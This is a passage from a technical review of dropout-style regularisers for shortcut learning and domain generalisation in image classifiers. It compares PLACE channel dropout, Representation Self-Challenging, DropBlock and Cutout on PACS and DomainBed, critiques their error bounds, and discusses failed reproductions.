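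They prove that when the learning of two features of unequal strength is coupled, making the stronger feature stronger lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof applies to networks so wide that their output is nearly linear in their parameters, trained with weight decay and without dropout.

Three groups have tested dropout on data with a known simple feature, and each time it failed to remedy shortcut learning. Dropout seems like a natural remedy because, when a mask removes the shortcut, the score goes back towards zero and the gradient recovers, which pushes the network to learn something else in that step. Zhang and Bottou's example of several perfect features relied on this effect.

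### Dropout in controlled tests

Shah and colleagues trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units on data with one linear feature and many seven-slab features. They tried dropout rates of 0, 0.05 and 0.10, each with strong and weak weight decay. They measured AUC, which is 1 when the classes are perfectly separated and 0.5 at chance. In all twelve settings, randomising the linear feature gave an AUC of 0.50, and randomising the slab features gave 1.00.

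These rates are very low. At 0.05, a given unit is missing in only one step out of twenty, and the linear-model penalty is a nineteenth as strong as at 0.5. The experiment therefore rules out light dropout as an easy fix but does not show what heavy dropout would do. Shah and colleagues also rotated the data at random, which spread every feature over all 50 inputs, so even masking inputs could not have removed the linear feature without also damaging the others.

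Pezeshki and colleagues used two-dimensional data in which the classes form two interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, a network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When a small gap separates them, a nearly straight boundary is enough, and the network ignores the vertical coordinate. With 500 hidden units, dropout did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did weight decay, batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training) or a different optimiser. The evidence is plots of boundaries averaged over ten runs, and the text gives no dropout rate. The test measures whether the network learns a second feature, which would help only if the first one failed, and it includes no unseen domain.

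Higher rates appear in *Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022), which studies networks that learn a series of tasks one after another. Lesort sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into two classes, means of transport (including horses) and other animals. The shortcut was a 2×2 square at a random position, with a different colour for each class and new colours for each task. The test images had no squares. When every training image in a single task had a square, the network was almost perfect on images with squares and close to random on images without them. When neither the training nor the test images had squares, a network reached 96.73% accuracy.

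Lesort tried dropout rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 just before the last layer and found no improvement over training without dropout. The position of the masks may help explain this, because by the last layer the network has already had the chance to copy the shortcut, a square's colour, into many units. Low rates cannot explain the result, and neither can a reversed correlation, because the shortcut is missing from the test images, which should favour dropout.

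A different penalty did help in two of these studies. Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed, penalises the square of the network's output scores. This stops the network from becoming increasingly confident through the shortcut, so the gradient for other features stays larger. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. The network still learned the colour but made less confident predictions from it. They chose the settings using the test domain, so one could not count on a gain this large in domain generalisation. In Lesort's experiments, spectral decoupling helped when every training image had a square, but plain training did better when at most 75% did.

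### One shortcut in many hidden units

Dropping an input removes its information before it reaches any hidden unit, while dropping a hidden unit removes only one copy of the information that unit carries. If a hundred units respond to grass, a random mask at a rate of 0.5 leaves about fifty of them, and rescaling doubles their output.

Suppose a shortcut adds 5 to the score of an example's correct class. If the shortcut uses one unit, a dropout rate of 0.5 makes its contribution 0 in half the steps and 10 in the other half. If it uses a hundred units that each contribute 0.05, the total still averages 5, but its standard deviation is only 0.5. The total then stays between 4 and 6 in about 95% of steps, so the gradient for other features stays tiny. The chance of dropping all hundred units in the same step is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Even at a dropout rate of 0.9, the standard deviation is only 1.5.

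In a linear model, dropout favours spreading weight over copies of a feature that the data already contain. A network can make its own copies, so dropout on hidden units probably leads it to store the shortcut in more places. The network may do this even without dropout. Shah and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network trained without dropout on data with one linear and one three-slab feature, every hidden unit ends up with a weight of about the same size on the linear feature, while the weights on the slab feature hardly move from their random starting values.

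The noise experiments by Lengerich and colleagues also fit this account. Dropout on the hidden units strongly reduced high-order interactions with 32 units per hidden layer, but had only a small effect with 128. Dropout on the inputs worked equally well at both widths. A wider layer has more room for copies, although these networks were fitting noise and had no shortcut to copy.

There may be no right dropout rate when the shortcut is copied across several units and the core signal depends on a combination of units. A training step teaches the network the core signal only if the mask removes the shortcut and keeps the core signal. If the shortcut occupies m units and the core signal needs k others, this happens with probability pᵐ(1−p)ᵏ at dropout rate p. The table gives that probability as a percentage of training steps.

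| Dropout rate p | Shortcut in 1 unit, core signal in 1 (%) | Shortcut in 1 unit, core signal in 4 (%) | Shortcut in 5 units, core signal in 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 0.0007 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 8.2 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 3.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

Low dropout rates almost never remove all five copies of a shortcut, and high rates almost never keep all four features of a combination. This count is too pessimistic, because removing most of the copies already restores some of the gradient and the core signal may have copies too. It also assumes independent masks. The odds would be different for a method that removes related units together or deliberately removes those the model relies on most.

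### Exact results for two-layer networks

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, analyse dropout in a "student" network trained on noisy labels from a fixed "teacher" network. Both networks have one hidden layer. The inputs are random, and the student trains with squared loss on a new example at every step. In the limit of infinitely many input features, a set of differential equations exactly describes how the student's hidden units align with the teacher's and with one another. The setup includes no shortcut in the data and no change of domain.

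Each of the student's units learns some of the teacher's signal and some noise. Early in training with dropout rate p, the noise within one unit grows in proportion to 1−p, but the noise that two units share grows in proportion to (1−p)², because both must be active for the same example. Dropout therefore makes the units' errors more independent, so they partly cancel when the network adds up the units' outputs. In one case with two student units, one teacher unit and a dropout rate of 0.32, dropout weakened each unit's alignment with the teacher but substantially lowered the test error. The best dropout rate rises with label noise and is close to zero when there is none. Mori and Mignacco find that dropout is unnecessary early in training if the learning rate is well chosen.

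Unlike this noise, a shortcut recurs in nearly all the training examples, so two units that learn from different examples will pick up different noise but the same shortcut. The benefit that Mori and Mignacco derive should therefore not extend to shortcuts, though they do not consider the question.

They also found that above a critical dropout rate, the student's units all stay alike. Without dropout, the units resemble one another at first but later specialise, each aligning mainly with a different teacher unit. The result holds for a student and teacher of equal width and a small learning rate. If it carries over to classifiers, heavy dropout could prevent a network from learning a core signal that requires different units to do different things.

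XOR is such a signal, since the smallest suitable network has four units pointing in four directions. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study what happens when the data also contain a linear shortcut. They train an ordinary two-layer network with logistic loss and without dropout, so their theorem concerns the problem that dropout is meant to solve. Each input consists of d random signs. The label depends on whether the first two signs match. The third sign is the shortcut, and it disagrees with the label in a fraction ρ of the examples.

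The shortcut and the XOR signal both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut starts ahead by a factor of about √d. Once it dominates, the network is confident on most examples and the gradient for the XOR signal becomes very small, much as in gradient starvation. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if ρ is much smaller than 1/log d, the shortcut still dominates after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR alone. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. The shortcut dominates in every hidden unit, so under these conditions any unit that dropout leaves active would still carry it.

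A network can learn XOR if the share of counterexamples, ρ, is large enough. In an idealised version with a single unit, the XOR signal grows at a rate of 2ρ(1−ρ)·ln((1−ρ)/ρ), which is 0.40 when ρ is 0.1 and 0.09 when ρ is 0.01. In simulations with ten hidden units, the network learned XOR when ρ was large enough, but it also kept the shortcut. Some units carried mainly the XOR signal and others mainly the shortcut. Dropping half the units at random removes, on average, half of each group, so the balance between them stays the same.

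## Dropping whole channels at random

A convolutional layer spreads a shortcut over many units from the start, without the network having to learn to do so. For example, a patch of grass that covers nine neighbouring positions produces nine nearly equal values in a channel. Ordinary dropout at a rate of one third removes all nine in only about one step in 20,000. After rescaling, the sum of the nine values has a standard deviation of 24% of its average, compared with 71% for a single value. For a patch that fills a 7×7 map, the standard deviation is 10% of the average, so the noise hardly affects the next layer.

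Tompson and colleagues explained the same effect in terms of gradients. Training updates each weight of a filter using the sum of the gradients from all positions. When dropout zeroes one position, its neighbour still contributes nearly the same gradient, so the sum shrinks but keeps its direction. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes a similar weakness in a method that randomly swaps weights instead of zeroing units, and proposes swapping whole filters.

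Channel dropout removes all the copies of a feature within a channel at once, but copies in other channels remain. If five channels respond to grass, dropping a random third of the channels removes all five in fewer than one training step in 200.

### How PLACE dropout works

Guo and colleagues built their method, PLACE ("progressive layer-wise and channel-wise"), on channel dropout. They tested it mainly on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with four main blocks of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels.

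For each batch of training images, PLACE picks one of the first three blocks at random. It sets a share p of that block's output channels to zero, chosen at random for each image. The rest of the network predicts the label from the remaining channels, and the usual classification loss updates all the weights. The published formula does not rescale the remaining channels.

The share p rises during training according to

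p(t) = P · (2/π) · arctan(t/4),

where P is the maximum share, 33% for PACS. Guo and colleagues call t the iteration, but it presumably counts passes through the training data (epochs), of which there are 30. If it counted batches, p would reach 90% of its maximum after 25 batches, and the schedule would be almost constant. Counted in epochs, p is 5% after the first epoch, 17% after the fourth, 25% after the tenth and 30% at the end. It never quite reaches 33%, and its average over training is about 25%.

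### Units, regions and channels on PACS

Guo and colleagues compared three versions of PLACE, one that removes single units, one that removes regions of the feature map and one that removes whole channels. The table shows accuracy on each PACS domain when that domain is unseen, averaged over five runs.

| What PLACE removes | Art (%) | Cartoon (%) | Sketch (%) | Photo (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
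| Nothing (baseline) | 80.19 | 77.19 | 73.48 | 95.71 | 81.64 |
| Single units | 81.20 | 78.11 | 73.26 | 95.40 | 81.99 |
| Regions | 82.08 | 77.90 | 78.18 | 95.07 | 83.31 |
| Whole channels | 82.60 | 78.33 | 81.47 | 95.65 | 84.51 |

Removing single units raises accuracy by 0.35 points, which is less than the baseline's spread of 0.39 between runs. Removing regions helps more than that, but less than removing channels. Guo and colleagues think this is because a region's effect depends on where it lands, since a region over the animal may remove too much and one over the background too little. Choosing between regions and channels at random gave 83.61%, close to the result for regions alone.

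Dropping channels raises average accuracy by 2.87 points, and about 70% of the total gain comes from sketches. Accuracy rises by 8.0 points on sketches, 2.4 on paintings and 1.1 on cartoons, and falls by 0.1 on photos, which left little room for improvement. The average gain on the three domains other than sketches is 1.2 points. With a ResNet-50, sketches again improved most, by 6.8 points.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* that sketches are the only PACS domain without colour. A network trained on photos, paintings and cartoons can rely on colour and surface texture, and removing the channels that carry them would teach it to use outlines as well. This explanation is plausible, but Guo and colleagues did not check which channels their networks relied on. Dropout is also not the only way to improve accuracy on sketches.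 When they used two kinds of data augmentation without dropout, accuracy rose to 81.41%, and adding PLACE raised it to 83.97%.

The sketch scores also vary between tests. In a separate comparison of PLACE's components, removing single units without the rising schedule averaged 81.99%, matching the average in the table above, but scored 75.90% on sketches instead of 73.26%. Adding the schedule raised the average to 82.38%, although this appears to be the same method that averaged 81.99% in the table.

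### One block at a time

Using a single random block seems to matter as much as which channels are removed. Guo and colleagues removed channels either from all three blocks in every step or from one random block, with and without the rising schedule.

| Where PLACE removes channels | Constant rate (%) | Rising rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three blocks at once | 81.85 | 83.38 |
| One random block | 84.05 | 84.51 |

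Dropping channels in all three blocks at a constant rate improves average accuracy by only 0.2 points, because a gain of 6.5 points on sketches is mostly offset by losses of 3.7 on photos, 1.2 on paintings and 0.8 on cartoons. Most of the sketch gain thus comes from channel dropout in any form, and restricting it to one block mainly prevents the losses on the other domains.

Part of that damage comes from removing too much. If a pattern depends on one channel in each of the three blocks, and every block drops a third of its channels, the pattern survives intact in 0.67³ = 30% of steps, compared with 67% when only one block drops channels. Lowering the rate to 11% in every block raises survival to 70%. These figures are rough because signals can also bypass parts of a ResNet. Guo and colleagues tested the 11% rate with the rising schedule and got 83.62% accuracy. At 22%, accuracy was 83.88%.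 Dropping channels in a single random block is therefore about 0.6 points better than the best all-block setting, a much smaller advantage than the 2.2 points in the constant-rate comparison.

They also varied which blocks PLACE could choose from, again with the rising schedule:

| Blocks available | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 81.64 ± 0.39 |
| First only | 82.81 ± 0.03 |
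| Second only | 83.63 ± 0.15 |
| Third only | 83.25 ± 0.13 |
| Fourth only | 81.48 ± 0.40 |
| Any of the first three | 84.51 ± 0.09 |
| Any of the four | 83.85 ± 0.12 |

Randomly dropping channels in the last block does not improve accuracy, and dropping them in all four blocks gives a worse result than dropping them in only the first three. Guo and colleagues suggest that the last block mostly holds information about the label, which random removal destroys. This would fit the earlier point about combinations, because features near the output already combine many simpler ones, and fewer layers remain to compensate for a missing feature.

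Other results are more favourable to dropping features in the last block. Huang and colleagues removed features at random from the end of the same kind of network, and accuracy rose from 79.94% to 81.22% with the best settings they found. *DomainDrop* (Guo, Qi and Shi, 2023) instead selects channels that reveal an image's domain and removes those. Applying this method to the last block alone raised accuracy from 81.00% to 83.72%, although the method also trains the network to make consistent predictions under different masks.

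The maximum dropout rate matters less than where dropout is applied. Average accuracy was 83.39% with a maximum of 20%, 84.01% with 25%, 84.51% with 33% and 84.13% with 40%. Guo and colleagues chose the first three blocks and the 33% maximum after seeing the accuracies on the target domains, so the best result in each comparison is probably somewhat optimistic.

### DropBlock and Cutout on unseen domains

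DropBlock and Cutout also remove regions, and *DomainDrop* compares them on PACS with ResNet-18. The baseline accuracy is 81.00%. Cutout, which blanks squares of the input, lowers it slightly to 80.60%, while DropBlock, which removes regions inside the network, raises it to 82.50%. DropBlock's gain is again mostly on sketches, where accuracy rises from 71.67% to 76.40%.

The Cutout and DropBlock scores in *DomainDrop* seem to come from Huang and colleagues, who reported 80.60% and 82.46% three years earlier, against a baseline of 79.94%. Against that baseline, Cutout gains 0.7 points instead of losing 0.4, and DropBlock gains 2.5. The Cutout row in *DomainDrop* also probably contains a copying error, because its score on cartoons is 77.20% where Huang and colleagues have 75.35%, and its four domain scores no longer average to 80.60%.

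Other tests found less benefit. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (2021) compared both methods with a plain ResNet-18 on PACS and found that neither was clearly better. A longer follow-up, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021), found the same on PACS and Office-Home. The first paper used the settings recommended by each method's inventors, whereas Huang and colleagues reported each method at its best setting. The recommended settings came from tests on familiar kinds of images, which may explain the weaker results.

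*CycleMix* (2024) also tests Cutout with a ResNet-50 in DomainBed. It reports an average of 84.2% for Cutout and 84.8% for ERM, but the domain scores in the same table average 84.4% and 83.5%, which puts Cutout ahead. The evidence on Cutout therefore points to an effect near zero. DropBlock's gain on PACS depends on who ran the test and how they chose the settings.

### The distance between domains, layer by layer

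To find out why dropout helps, Guo and colleagues measured how differently a network responds to source and target images. For each block, they averaged every channel over all positions and all images of a domain, which gives one number per channel. They then took the Euclidean distance between the numbers for each source domain and those for the target, and averaged it over the source domains:

d = (1/K) Σ ‖z̄ₛ − z̄ₜ‖,

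where K is the number of source domains, z̄ₛ holds the channel averages for source domain s, and z̄ₜ those for the target. They compared this distance with and without channel dropout, using paintings as the target on PACS and real-world images on Office-Home.

Dropout in a given block increased the distance in that block and reduced it in the neighbouring ones. Wherever they placed it, the distance fell in the fourth block, whose output determines the prediction. They interpreted this to mean that noise in one block forces the blocks around it to learn features that withstand it. They also argued for using dropout in one block at a time, because dropout in the second block reduces the distance in the third, and dropout in the third would increase it again. A later measurement on PACS partly supported this. Dropout in all three blocks at lower rates increased the distance in the second block,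 while dropout in one random block at a time reduced it in all four.

However, a smaller distance does not by itself make a classifier better. A network that gave the same output for every image would have a distance of zero. The distance also depends on the scale of the activations, so if dropout made all of them 20% smaller, the distance would fall by 20% even though the domains would be just as easy to tell apart. On PACS, the layer-by-layer comparison also used paintings as the target, but most of the gain in accuracy occurs on sketches.

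*DomainDrop* compares methods using a similar distance. Between source and target domains, the distance was 7.25 for the baseline and 6.17 for PLACE. It was 7.27 for FACT, a method that augments images by altering their frequency content, yet FACT and PLACE have the same accuracy of 84.51% in that paper. A method can therefore improve accuracy on unseen domains without reducing this distance. There is no clear link across benchmarks either. PLACE reduced the distance between source domains by 19% on PACS and by under 3% on VLCS, but Guo and colleagues reported the larger gain in accuracy on VLCS.

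### The error bound and its assumptions

Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They state that with probability at least 1−δ,

R_T ≤ R_S + ξ √[(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2N)].

Here R_T and R_S are the average losses on the target and source domains, |H| is the number of classifiers that training can choose from, and N is the number of training examples. The factor ξ is the largest change in the source loss that a dropout mask can cause. The paper argues that PLACE makes ξ smaller and N larger, which would bring the bound on the target loss closer to the source loss.

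The bound assumes that target images are perturbed versions of source images, and the perturbations in the definition of ξ are dropout masks. But a mask can only remove features, such as the grass behind a cow. It cannot put the cow on sand or turn a photograph into a line drawing. Suppose the network that classifies cows and camels by background encodes the background in most channels of every block. No mask that drops a third of one block's channels can remove this information, so ξ is close to zero. The source loss is also low, so if the bound applied, the target loss would be about as low. But the network is right only half the time on evenly mixed backgrounds. The bound does not apply there because those target images are not masked source images.

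Guo and colleagues adapted their bound from Huang and colleagues, replacing the factor 2ξ + 1 with ξ. When masks have no effect, the original bound still includes the ordinary error from having a limited sample, but in the new version that error vanishes, even with ten training images. The original also limits how far the trained classifier's source loss can exceed the target loss of the best source classifier, which is not a limit on the trained classifier's target loss. Huang and colleagues analysed only the top of the network and treated the features below it as fixed, while PLACE masks and retrains the blocks that produce those features.

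The claim about N depends on the masks being varied. Guo and colleagues argue that masking different layers corresponds to different changes in the input image, so they count the resulting variants as extra data. But N in bounds of this kind counts independent examples, and a thousand masked versions of one photograph all show the same cow on the same grass. If 95% of the cows in the source data stand on grass, 95% of the masked cows also come from pictures with grass. More variety can also loosen the bound. Since ξ is the largest change over all masks, allowing more kinds of mask can only increase it or leave it the same for a given network.

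The argument that ξ shrinks assumes that removing features raises the loss and that the learning rate is small. Under these conditions, training on masked features lowers the masked loss faster than the unmasked loss, so the gap between them closes. The gap also closed in the experiments. This confirms that the network learns to tolerate masks, as it was trained to do, but does not show whether it also tolerates a new domain.

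### Raising the rate or using dropout only early

The rising schedule adds 0.5 points when PLACE removes channels from one random block, and 1.5 points when it removes them from all three. Guo and colleagues justify the schedule by arguing that a network overfits little at first and more as training continues. But the schedule also lowers the average rate from 33% to about 25%, which could itself help, particularly when three blocks lose channels at once. They did not test a constant rate of 25%, which would separate the two effects. Curriculum dropout, an older method that applies a rising rate to ordinary dropout, scored 81.11% in their comparison, below the baseline.

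Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, recommend nearly the opposite for small models. They trained networks on ImageNet and found that dropout brought each batch's gradient closer to the gradient from the whole dataset for roughly the first 1,000 steps, then moved it further from it. They therefore used dropout only at the start of training, typically for the first 50 epochs. This lowered the final training loss as well as the test error, so early dropout was helping the network fit the data.

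The reverse order worked better for large models that overfit. The table shows the accuracy of a small and a large vision transformer on ordinary ImageNet test images. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The large model used stochastic depth, which skips whole layers.

| Schedule | Small model, dropout (%) | Large model, stochastic depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
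| None | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Constant | 71.5 | 81.6 |
| Rising steadily | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Early only | 76.7 | not tested |
| Late only | not tested | 82.3 |

Liu and colleagues say a model is overfitting if constant dropout improves its results, and underfitting if dropout makes them worse. A ResNet-18 trained on a few thousand PACS images probably overfits by this definition, so the rising schedule in PLACE doesn't contradict their findings. However, their rule concerns test images of the same kind as the training images, while Guo and colleagues measured accuracy only on other domains. On two other large architectures, Liu and colleagues found no late dropout settings that clearly improved on a constant rate.

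They also tested the finished models on images that differ from the ImageNet training photographs.

| Test images | Small, no dropout (%) | Small, early dropout (%) | Large, constant stochastic depth (%) | Large, late stochastic depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 76.3 | 76.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| Newly collected photographs | 63.7 | 65.0 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 10.2 | 11.6 | 25.9 | 27.3 |
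| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 36.3 | 37.3 | 47.0 | 48.3 |
| Sketches | 24.2 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| Photographs with altered textures | 12.3 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 21.1 |

Both schedules improved accuracy on every kind of image and reduced errors on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs. The gains on unfamiliar images were between 0.5 and 1.7 points, not much larger than those on ordinary images, and may simply reflect better models overall. Early dropout gained half a point on sketches, far less than the eight points that PLACE gained on sketches in PACS. Liu and colleagues did not report these tests for the schedules that lowered ordinary accuracy, such as constant dropout in the small model. Those schedules could still have helped on sketches, because removing channels from all three blocks at a constant rate on PACS lowered accuracy on photos but raised it considerably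 on sketches.

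## Dropping the features a model relies on most

Random channel dropout rarely removes all the channels that respond to grass in the same training step. A method that first identifies the channels the prediction depends on could remove them all in every step. Huang and colleagues built such a method, Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which acts on the last feature map, just before the classifier. It resembles the game of Globerson and Roweis, in which an adversary deletes the features whose loss does the most damage. But RSC deletes features the network has learned and estimates the damage from gradients.

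### One training step of RSC

RSC first passes a batch of images through the network as usual. For each image, it computes the gradient of the true class's score with respect to every value in the last feature map. A large positive gradient means a small increase in that value would raise the score a lot.

RSC then randomly chooses whether to average these gradients over positions, which gives one number per channel, or over channels, which gives one number per position. It sets the top third of channels (or positions) by average to zero. The classifier makes a new prediction from the remaining features, and the loss on that prediction is used to update the whole network. At test time, the network uses every feature.

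Only a third of the images in each batch keep their masks, and the model trains on the rest unmasked. Huang and colleagues tried choosing which images keep their masks at random and by their loss, and found that choosing by loss worked slightly better. Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, gives a formula that keeps the mask on the images where masking lowers the true class's probability most.

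For example, suppose the last feature map has six channels, and a classifier separates cows from camels with a single score that is positive for cows. On a picture of a cow in a meadow, the channels might contribute to this score as follows.

| Channel responds to | Average activation | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| green areas | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| grass texture | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
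| horns | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| legs | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| hide | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| sky | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The score is 5.7, so the model gives "cow" a probability of 99.7% and the loss is 0.003. RSC mutes the two channels with the largest gradients, those for green areas and grass texture. The score falls to 1.4, the probability falls to 80%, and the loss rises to 0.22. The gradient with respect to the score becomes about 59 times larger, so the picture now has a noticeable effect on the weights for horns, legs and hide. This counters gradient starvation, in which a shortcut that already produces confident predictions leaves almost no gradient for other features.

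However, a ResNet averages each channel over all positions and then applies a linear layer, so a channel's gradient depends only on its weight and doesn't measure how much the channel contributes to the score. At any point in training, channel-wise RSC therefore mutes the same channels in every picture of a cow, including a cow on a beach, where the grass channels are already inactive. If the weight for horns were 1.0 instead of 0.5, RSC would mute horns and green areas rather than grass texture, even though grass texture adds 1.6 to the score and horns would add only 1.0.

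The same averaging gives every position in a channel an identical gradient, so the position-wise version cannot rank them. Schmidt points out that the paper does not mention this problem, although the official code works around it by taking the gradients from the previous convolutional layer and halving their resolution to fit. Anyone who implemented the method from the paper alone would get a different algorithm.

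### Targeted and random removal compared

Huang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which features to mute, using a ResNet-18 on PACS, to see whether the choice matters. Each rule muted half the positions in half the examples of each batch.

| Positions muted | Average accuracy on unseen domains (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.94 |
| Random | 81.05 |
| Highest activations | 82.03 |
| Highest gradients | 82.91 |

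Removing features at random raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and choosing them by gradient added another 1.9. Muting a third of the positions instead of half raised accuracy to 83.95%, and applying the masks to a third of each batch raised it to 84.17%. Alternating between positions and channels raised it to 85.15%, compared with 81.22% for random removal. This is the paper's main result for this network. Like the best PLACE result, it is probably somewhat optimistic, because the comparisons used the target domains.

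As with PLACE, accuracy improved most on sketches, by about ten points, while accuracy on photos stayed nearly the same. RSC also raised a ResNet-50's ordinary ImageNet accuracy by about one point, so part of its benefit may be general regularisation, unrelated to domain shift.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues later used the RSC code to compare random and gradient-based masks for four kinds of removal, again on PACS with a ResNet-18.

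| What the mask removes | Random (%) | Largest gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 79.88 | 83.01 |
| Square regions (DropBlock) | 79.2 | 83.15 |
| Whole channels | 80.65 | 83.22 |
| Positions or channels (RSC) | 81.73 | 83.90 |

Choosing what to remove by gradient rather than at random helped in all four comparisons. The random DropBlock score seems to come from another paper, since it has fewer decimal places than the rest, but the other three comparisons show gains of 2.2 to 3.1 points. With gradient-based masks, the four kinds of removal score within a point of one another, so the choice of features to remove seems to matter more here than the shape of the mask. These results are the best evidence that targeting improves on random removal at the same place in the network, although they come from one benchmark and from researchers who were proposing their own targeted method.

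### Reruns of RSC

Three groups have rerun RSC on PACS with a ResNet-18, and none has matched the published 85.15%.

| Source of the result | Art (%) | Cartoon (%) | Sketch (%) | Photo (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 83.43 | 80.31 | 80.85 | 95.99 | 85.15 |
| Michalkiewicz and colleagues | 80.73 | 79.22 | 81.48 | 94.16 | 83.90 |
| Schmidt | 80.41 | 77.53 | 80.79 | 93.73 | 83.12 |
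| Guo and colleagues | 82.03 | 77.39 | 75.64 | 95.63 | 82.67 |

Schmidt ran the official code five times for each target domain. The five averages range from 82.55% to 83.99%, so variation between runs does not explain the shortfall. Choosing the best of the five runs for each domain still gives only 84.20%. Guo and colleagues used the official code with the published settings and suspected that a difference in hardware caused the shortfall. They cite three other papers that report the same problem.

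In a notice published with their code, Huang and colleagues say that reproducing their results exactly requires the same hardware, software and random seed. They suggest using a larger batch and stopping training early, and they later changed RSC so that its difficulty rises during training, to reduce fluctuations between machines. A gain that depends on the machine is hard to attribute to the idea behind the method.

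The gain from RSC varies between studies. Huang and colleagues reported 5.2 points over their baseline, while Guo and colleagues found 1.0 point because their baseline was stronger and their RSC score lower. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, PLACE beat RSC by 1.8 points. At the end of the network, targeted removal beats random removal, but random removal in earlier blocks can do better than either.

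Results with the larger ResNet-50 are less favourable to RSC. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list RSC's published PACS score as 87.8%, but in their own test suite, DomainBed, it scored 85.2% and ERM scored 85.5%. On Office-Home, RSC scored 65.5% and ERM 66.5%.

The deficit is larger on DomainNet, where RSC averaged 38.90% and the ERM baseline 40.50%. RSC was 7.2 points worse on clipart and between 1.1 and 1.8 points worse on infographics, paintings, quickdraw and real images. It was better only on sketches, by 3.4 points. The RSC and ERM scores may come from different test runs, but using the ERM average of 41.2% from the first version of DomainBed would make the deficit larger. One possible but untested reason is that telling 345 classes apart takes many fine distinctions, so removing a third of the classifier's strongest features may do more harm.

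RSC's accuracy also seems to depend on how researchers choose among trained models. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) tested twelve methods under two selection rules: the usual one, which uses accuracy on held-out source images, and a new one. Switching to the new rule lowered RSC's accuracy from 85.2% to 81.3% on PACS and from 78.6% to 76.1% on VLCS. Under that rule, RSC had the lowest accuracy of the twelve methods on both datasets.

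### When the strongest feature is the core one

RSC mutes the features a network relies on most, whether or not they are spurious. If a network already recognises cows mainly by their shape, RSC mutes the shape and trains the network to use the grass. Guo and colleagues note more generally that, without target data, unsuitable guidance can harm accuracy on unseen domains.

Huang and colleagues answer with a child learning to tell cats from dogs in a picture book. The child notices that the cats have chubby faces, which is enough to identify every picture. When asked for more differences, she notices the ears and body size. She doesn't forget the faces, and she is better prepared for real animals, where no single clue is always enough. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the first clue was good, because RSC adds clues and the network can still use the first at test time. The unmasked two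 thirds of each batch also keep training the network on its strongest features.

The reply is sound if most of the additional features are core features. Suppose RSC succeeds completely and the network gives every predictive feature equal weight, so that its prediction is a majority vote. In the earlier example with two core features and one spurious feature, this vote is 65.6% accurate when the spurious correlation reverses, compared with 5% for a model that follows the spurious feature.

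Now suppose there is one core feature, which is always right, and two independent spurious features, each right 95% of the time in the source data and 5% of the time in the reversed domain. A network that relies on the core feature is 100% accurate in every domain. The majority vote of the three features is wrong whenever both spurious features are wrong, which happens in 0.95² ≈ 90% of images in the reversed domain. Here RSC would reduce accuracy in that domain from 100% to about 10%. Real networks are unlikely to reach either extreme, but which case a dataset resembles depends on features that nobody has labelled.

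Huang and colleagues also give a formal argument, which rests on five assumptions:

1. The classifier comes from a finite set, there are two classes, and the loss simply counts errors.
2. One classifier in the set is the best in every domain, because the true concept of a cat is the same everywhere.
3. Images in every domain are variations on examples that contain only the true features, with the remaining features filled in arbitrarily.
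4. Muting the most predictive features raises the loss.
5. The learning rate is very small.

They use the first three to derive the error bound that Guo and colleagues later adapted. The bound grows with ξ, the effect of muting on the loss. They use the other two to argue that training reduces ξ. Suppose the loss with muted features is γ times the ordinary loss, where γ is greater than 1. A small step with learning rate η lowers the muted loss by η‖g‖², where g is its gradient. The ordinary loss has gradient g/γ, so it falls by only η‖g‖²/γ. The gap between the two losses therefore shrinks by η‖g‖²(1 − 1/γ).

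This calculation treats γ as constant during the step. The gap is then always γ−1 times the ordinary loss, so any training that lowers the ordinary loss, including ERM, also shrinks the gap. The argument therefore does not show that RSC has an advantage. The second assumption also rules out the hard part of the objection only in principle. A classifier that is best everywhere may exist, but RSC has no way to select it over one that uses the background, which can fit the source data just as well.

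In Coloured MNIST, the strongest feature in training is known to be spurious. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time in the training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain, while the digit's shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in every domain. A network should therefore rely mostly on colour, which is the case that suits RSC best. With the usual way of choosing a model, *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* reports 10.2% accuracy for RSC, which is in line with the other eleven methods and about what a model gets by following colour alone.

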